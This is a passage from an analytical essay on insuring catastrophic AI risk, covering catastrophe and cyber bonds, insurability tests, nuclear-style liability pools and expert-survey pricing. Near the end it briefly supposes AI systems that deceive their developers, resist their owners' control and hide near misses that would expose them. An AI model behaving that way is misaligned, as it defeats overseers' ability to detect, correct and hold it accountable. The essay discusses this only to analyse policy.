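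An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing, because too few of the deaths were in a second country. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, but the outbreak did not meet all the bonds' conditions until April, when more than 130,000 people had died worldwide. The payout was $195.84 million for 64 countries, or about $3 million each. The World Bank later dropped its plans for a second issue.

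The example is discouraging because the contract worked as written and the money still came late. This happened even though epidemiologists know how to count deaths, the calculation was independent, and investors accepted the terms. A trigger that investors accept can still be bad for the people it is supposed to help, and an AI trigger would start with much worse measurements.

### Cyber bonds

Cyber bonds are the closest investment to AI catastrophe bonds already available. A cyberattack using AI could trigger one if the underlying insurance policies cover the attack. The insurer Beazley sponsored the first cyber bond in January 2023. That November, AXIS Capital sponsored a $75 million bond that Insurance Journal (2023) describes as the first to reach public debt markets. Artemis lists four larger bonds that Beazley has sponsored since then, from $140 million in December 2023 to $300 million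 at the end of 2025.

Most cyber catastrophe bonds pay on the sponsor's own losses. One exception is a Swiss Re bond, which according to Artemis starts to pay when a cyber event costs the insurance industry $9 billion and pays out in full at $11.5 billion. The Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, notes that most recent cyber bonds pay only if a single event costs more than a set amount. Investors in the early cyber bonds wanted more compensation than they did for bonds covering other kinds of disaster.

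By early September 2026, no new public cyber bonds had been issued that year. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) attributes this to conditions in the wider insurance market. *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge* (Willard, 2026) reports a similar view from the rating agency S&P, that insurers had little need for bonds because ordinary reinsurance was plentiful. The gap ended on November 23, when Beazley began seeking at least $200 million from a new cyber bond (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*).

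The investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should hold up well even when AI models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos become widely available. It reasoned that the bonds count each event separately and start to pay only at high losses, according to Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*. If AI doubled the number of ordinary ransomware attacks, insurers would pay out far more, but bond investors might lose nothing.

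That is reassuring for investors, but it leaves sponsors unprotected against one of the likelier ways AI could raise their losses. The argument also depends on what counts as one event. If thousands of criminals used the same model to exploit the same flaw in one month, insurers would want to count the attacks as a single event, while investors would want to count each one separately.

### Would the price reveal the risk?

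Suppose a developer's bond sells and investors charge 12% a year. That price fits equally well with an expected loss of 2%, if investors charge six times the expected loss, or 6%, if they charge twice the expected loss. Both multiples are within the range that investors have received in recent years, so the price alone leaves the risk uncertain by a factor of three.

The AI risk bond formula has the same gap. With a safe return of 4%, investors would want about 12 points extra if they put the chance of a payout at 5.8% and a is 1, or if they put it at 2% and a is 2.5. An observer who sees only the price can't work out how likely investors think a payout is without knowing how much they dislike the risk (a). Hurricane investors don't have this problem because a catastrophe model gives them the expected loss before the sale. For AI, the price is supposed to provide that estimate.

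Changes in the price over time are hard to interpret too. The average multiple fell from 6.87 in the third quarter of 2023 to 3.68 in the fourth, according to figures in Artemis' *Cat bond investors secured higher risk-adjusted returns in 2023 as multiple rises*. The price of an AI bond that followed the market could have fallen by almost half in three months without any improvement in safety.

A failed bond sale might be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume, as Reti and Weil argue, but investors may also stay away because they don't understand the contract or don't trust the trigger. USAA failed to sell its hurricane bond in 1996 and had more buyers than it needed in 1997, though Florida's hurricane risk had not fallen in between.

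Developers also know things that investors don't, including what their unreleased models can do and how many near misses they have had. A 12% price will attract only developers that privately think their risk is high. Investors who realize this will charge everyone more, which drives away the safest developers first. Proponents suggest disclosure and audits as a solution. These would help, but most of the information in the price would then come from the auditors.

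Trout and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think the complexity of the bonds and developers' private knowledge limit how much could be learned from the price, and that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. They add that bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full amount of cover in advance, and that they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Weil is a co-author, though according to the paper, co-authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

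The bond's price would also reflect stock market risk. Unlike a hurricane, an AI disaster big enough to trigger a bond would probably also cause technology shares to fall sharply, so investors would lose on both at once. AXA IM Alts' *More diverse ILS landscape not necessarily more diversified portfolios* gives a similar warning about newer risks such as cyberattacks. If investors mind losing a dollar in a crash twice as much as losing one in a normal year, they would price a 2% risk as if it were 4%, before adding anything for uncertainty.

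Reti and Weil acknowledge the problem and reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares while they hold the bonds. Some hedge funds would probably do this. But the bet loses money while the shares rise, and investors would pass that cost on to the developer. The bond's price would then partly reflect opinions about technology shares.

The price also could not reflect the full size of a disaster, because investors can lose only their principal. Once the bond is used up, they lose the same amount whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $5 trillion. At best, the price would show how likely losses are to reach the layer the bond covers. One reader of AI Frontiers objected that in the catastrophes people fear most, there would be no courts and no industry left to measure anything. The price would leave out those catastrophes too, because investors would not charge for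 an outcome in which no one was left to collect.

Comparisons between developers are more promising. If two developers sold separate bonds on the same day, with the same trigger and the same amount of cover, and one had to pay 12% while the other paid 8%, market-wide conditions could not explain the difference, and it would be decent evidence that investors thought the first developer was riskier. But this only works if each developer sells its own bond and investors set the whole price. If all five developers shared one pool of collateral and an index fixed their surcharges by formula, the difference in what they paid would only reflect their scores on the index.

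## Whether AI losses can be insured, and who would pay for the largest

Nobody has yet sold an AI catastrophe bond, so AI losses fall on ordinary insurance policies, on the companies that cause them, or on the victims. The share that insurance covers depends on which losses insurers can cover at a profit.

### Four tests and three losses

An insurer wants many customers whose losses are independent. It also wants losses to be accidental, and definite enough that both sides can agree on what happened and what it cost. It has to be able to estimate the chance of a loss, and customers have to be willing to pay the resulting premium.

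| Test | A chatbot's wrong answer | A fault in a model that thousands of firms use | A disaster that kills many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent exposures | Yes | Many, but they fail together | No, only a few developers |
| Accidental and definite loss | Usually | Unclear when it began or what it cost | Deaths are definite, but the cause may be disputed or deliberate |
| Calculable chance | Yes, from tests and early claims | Not yet | Only from expert opinion |
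| Affordable premium | Yes | For low limits | For a small part of the loss |

The chatbot is an ordinary insurance risk, much like an employee who gives customers bad advice.

Losses from a shared AI model are hard to insure mainly because they are not independent. Suppose an insurer sells 5,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit and a $100,000 annual premium, so it collects $500 million a year. If 40% of its customers rely on the same model and a fault costs each of them the full limit, the insurer owes $20 billion, or 40 years of premiums.

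The third case is a disaster that kills 100,000 people, which is a $1 trillion loss if each death is counted as $10 million. The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that deadly at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match leading virologists. The extra 1.2 percentage points add $12 billion a year in expected losses, which is 240 times the $50 million a year that Reti and Weil hoped five developers would spend on bonds. Even if developers spent that much, no insurer could hold $1 trillion ready for claims. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could handle AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain.

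Insurers also use a longer list of nine tests, the Berliner criteria. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Geneva Association found in 2025 that generative AI fails three of them and has difficulty meeting five more. A single assessment of all generative AI is not very informative, because it groups risks as different as chatbot errors and an AI-enabled epidemic.

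### What insurers cover in 2026

Romanosky and Robinson, of the research organization RAND, spent much of 2026 reading the policy forms that US insurers file with state regulators. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some cover them, and most have policies that don't mention AI, as Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. One insurer can do all three in different lines of business.

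The exclusions vary in breadth. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for injury and property damage from generative AI. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use ISO's forms, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have added these exclusions. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, under which even an executive sued by shareholders for exaggerating what the company's AI can do would not be covered. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing cover less visibly, by changing definitions and application questions at renewal.

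Among the insurers that cover AI, Munich Re offers the widest protection, including for biased or invented output. AXA XL covers poisoned training data, and Coalition covers deepfake scams that trick people into transferring money. Start-ups such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sell standalone AI policies. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* also lists Testudo, which launched in January 2026. Limits are generally in the tens of millions of dollars, enough for a serious lawsuit but not for a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they pool their data and agree on standards.

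Most of insurers' exposure to AI losses is silent coverage, under policies that neither name nor exclude those losses. Trout and colleagues put it at over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. A customer with such a policy may well be covered but may have to sue to get paid, and the insurer has charged nothing for the risk and does not know how large it is. Terrorism was also covered silently before September 2001, and Trout and colleagues fear that insurers would withdraw after an AI disaster as they did after the attacks. They estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew and companies stopped investing.

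In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one specialist defends exclusions, arguing that underwriters who can't exclude part of a risk may refuse all of it. Even Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to cover much more AI risk, advise them to exclude losses from failures at the big model providers for now.

*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Cyber insurance also began with silent coverage and a few small policies, and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The prediction is probably right for everyday losses. But cyber insurers have stayed profitable partly by excluding losses from war and failures of public infrastructure, the cyber losses most like those from an AI catastrophe.

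Insurers will not learn much about catastrophes from the claims they are seeing now. RAND examined 249 generative AI lawsuits, of which 150 concern intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involve misinformation or deepfakes.

In its October 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over an omission, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. More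 concretely, Anthropic disclosed that insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it has promised to cover some legal losses of others without any upper limit (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

### Companies that cannot pay

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Now suppose a safety measure costing $300 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it.

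Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the damages a court could award, and so the damages don't deter it. It won't buy $100 billion of insurance voluntarily, because most of that cover would protect other people. The usual remedy is to make insurance compulsory, as most places do for drivers. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion, and the safety measure would pay for itself by cutting the premium to $500 million.

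This works only if the insurer can tell that the measure halves the risk and can pay $100 billion. With compulsory cover of $20 billion, close to what private insurers might be able to provide, the measure would save the company $100 million in premiums and $50 million in its own expected losses. Together, these savings would still cover only half of the measure's cost.

The biggest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, which makes them less judgment-proof than the one in the example. But much of that value comes from investors' expectations of future profits, and a disaster could destroy it long before a court awarded damages.

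In the 2024 paper on nuclear insurance, Trout adds that the leading developers may be those who most underestimate the danger. If insurance were compulsory, they would have to pay premiums now, whatever they believed. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* likewise recommends compulsory cover for certain AI uses, and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for some AI harms. No US federal law requires frontier developers to carry catastrophe insurance.

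### Four ways to pay for a catastrophe

Several proposals would extend cover past the point where private insurers stop.

| Proposal | Who pays | Price | Incentive to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual | All member developers | Premiums that the mutual sets for each member | Members inspect one another |
| Shared residual liability | The developer at fault, then its competitors | None in advance | Competitors watch one another |
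| Nuclear-style layers | The operator's insurer, then all operators, then the state | Risk-based at the bottom, flat higher up | Strongest in the bottom layer |
| Government indemnity | The state, which collects fees from developers | Fees based on a survey of experts | Safer developers pay less |

A mutual is an insurer that its customers own, so each member pays for the others' mistakes. American nuclear utilities have one, and it requires its members to join an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI mutual would be harder to run because AI developers guard their methods from one another, whereas utilities rarely competed for customers and could let each other's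 engineers in. Five members would also be too few to spread a catastrophic loss, since a $100 billion loss would cost each of them $20 billion.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay for all the damage it causes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. They would then have a reason to watch each other and to press for common safety rules. No one would have to estimate the risk in advance, which is an advantage because the estimates are poor. But a careful developer could be ruined by a competitor's system that it had no power to inspect or stop, and the developer most likely to cause a disaster would benefit most.

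**Nuclear-style layers.** The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 splits the cost of an American reactor accident into layers. The operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If the accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. Above that, liability ends and Congress decides what to do for the victims. Split among some 95 reactors, $16 billion is about $168 million each, but if five AI developers split the same amount, each would owe $3.2 billion.

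Trout's version for AI would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a cap. The cap keeps premiums affordable, and Trout doubts that raising it far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. The nuclear precedent also shows how easily pricing can fail to reward safety. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. But when the government charged for its own promise to pay, it multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

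*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify AI losses and charge for this according to the risk. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a regular survey would estimate how likely they are. The respondents would include AI developers, since they know the most.

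Developers have an obvious reason to understate the risk, so the survey uses a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns money if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether a certain disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening within a year. On average, respondents predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. The score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

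- Yes: ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47
- No: ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22

This rewards honesty because people take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who is privately worried expects more colleagues to say yes than an unworried expert does. The unworried experts lower the average prediction for "yes", so the worried expert can expect the actual share of "yes" answers to exceed it. Likewise, an unworried expert does best by saying no. Honesty is the best strategy only if most other people are honest and nobody has a stronger reason to lie.

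Trout therefore wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents, with heavy fines for collusion. A developer would either earn so much from honest answers that lying to lower its fee wasn't worth it, or have its answers left out when the agency calculates its fee. The second option discards what the developer knows about its own system, which was the reason for asking it. It also gives the developer a motive to exaggerate, because a higher estimate raises its competitors' fees but not its own.

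The larger problem is that the method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is correct, so it would not reveal a mistake they all share. Hurricane modellers can at least compare their rates with a century of storms, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using quadratic financing to top up projects that several developers support. A project that one developer funds with $100 million would get nothing extra, but a project that four developers fund with $25 million each would end up with $400 million.

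### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by inspecting clients, charging risky ones more and refusing the worst. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out when these efforts should outweigh moral hazard. There must be a problem for insurers to correct, such as companies that couldn't pay the damages they would owe, or a race that leads companies to neglect safety. Insurers must also have both the means and the motive to correct it.

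Trout argues that both conditions are most likely to hold for catastrophes that hurt bystanders, because bystanders, unlike customers, can't punish a company whose product harms them. Trout prefers a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few large developers for catastrophes only. Competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can use, and they may cut prices and relax standards to win customers. Trout doesn't expect the specialized insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to carry the cover, and would forbid them to meet that requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

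Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, which draws on cybersecurity. Cyber insurers long relied on questionnaires that soon went out of date. In earlier work with Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers send clients who suffer an attack to lawyers, who often tell the technical investigators not to write a report in case it comes out in court. The insurer then learns little about what went wrong. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to copy this emergency service and also to turn "every loss into a learning opportunity", but the evidence from cyber insurance suggests that the service may make it harder to learn from losses.

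Trout and colleagues offer evidence that cyber insurers make their clients safer. From 2018 to 2024, the quarter of insurers with the lowest claims relative to premiums paid out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market as a whole. But insurers selected for low payouts would beat the average even if they had only been lucky, and they may have picked safer clients without making anyone safer. A survey of German businesses provides better evidence. It found that over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured firms and 250% across the economy. Even so, firms that buy cyber insurance may be the ones that were already improving their security.

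Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff less than their titles suggest. Trout accepts that cyber insurers face a special difficulty, since criminals may attack more when they know an insurer will pay the ransom. The thousands of businesses that use AI will probably buy cover in a market like the one for cyber insurance, where Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts apply. Something closer to nuclear insurance could cover a handful of developers, but only if a government chose to create it.

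### Losses that nobody could collect

Liability, insurance and government backing all fail for human extinction. Levine (2025) writes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wipes out humanity, "there will be no humans left to sue". The developer would owe nothing, so liability gives it no reason to avoid extinction. An insurance policy could never pay out, so it would be worthless to a buyer, and no government would be left to cover the losses.

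*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers before a disaster happens, through punitive damages for smaller harms that came close to something worse. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster that no one could compensate, and a 10% chance of causing a small accident of the same kind. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion. If a court adds $10 billion to the damages for the small accident, the developer faces an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as if it could pay for the disaster.

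But the court would have to know both probabilities, and Trout expects juries' estimates to be erratic. Trout also doubts that such damages are constitutional and suspects that developers would spend more on lawyers than on safety. A $10 billion award may also be more than the developer can pay. Insurance is the usual remedy, but several states, including New York and California, forbid it for punitive damages.

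In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) proposed a formula for the damages an AI developer would owe after an accident. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that people lose control of it.) The formula is (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm done, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deception and resistance to the owners' control. With M at $1 million and F at 3, the developer would owe $405 million for an accident that did $4 million of harm and to which four of the signs contributed.

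A formula is more predictable than a jury, but its result depends heavily on F, and nobody knows how to choose F. Two of the eight signs are that the system acts as an agent and that it can do a wide range of tasks. Ordinary commercial products in 2026 show both signs, so setting F at 3 would make many routine accidents cost nine times as much for no good reason.

Both proposals also depend on small accidents happening before a catastrophe. A system capable of deceiving its developers might avoid accidents that would expose it, and a developer that expects to pay huge damages for a near miss has a strong motive to hide one.

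Trout's fee on training runs avoids this problem because it works as a tax that the developer pays before anything happens, so nobody has to survive a catastrophe to collect. But at $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee for a single training run. A one-in-a-thousand chance would add $80 trillion, which amounts to a ban. The experts' estimates of that chance could easily differ by more than a factor of a thousand.
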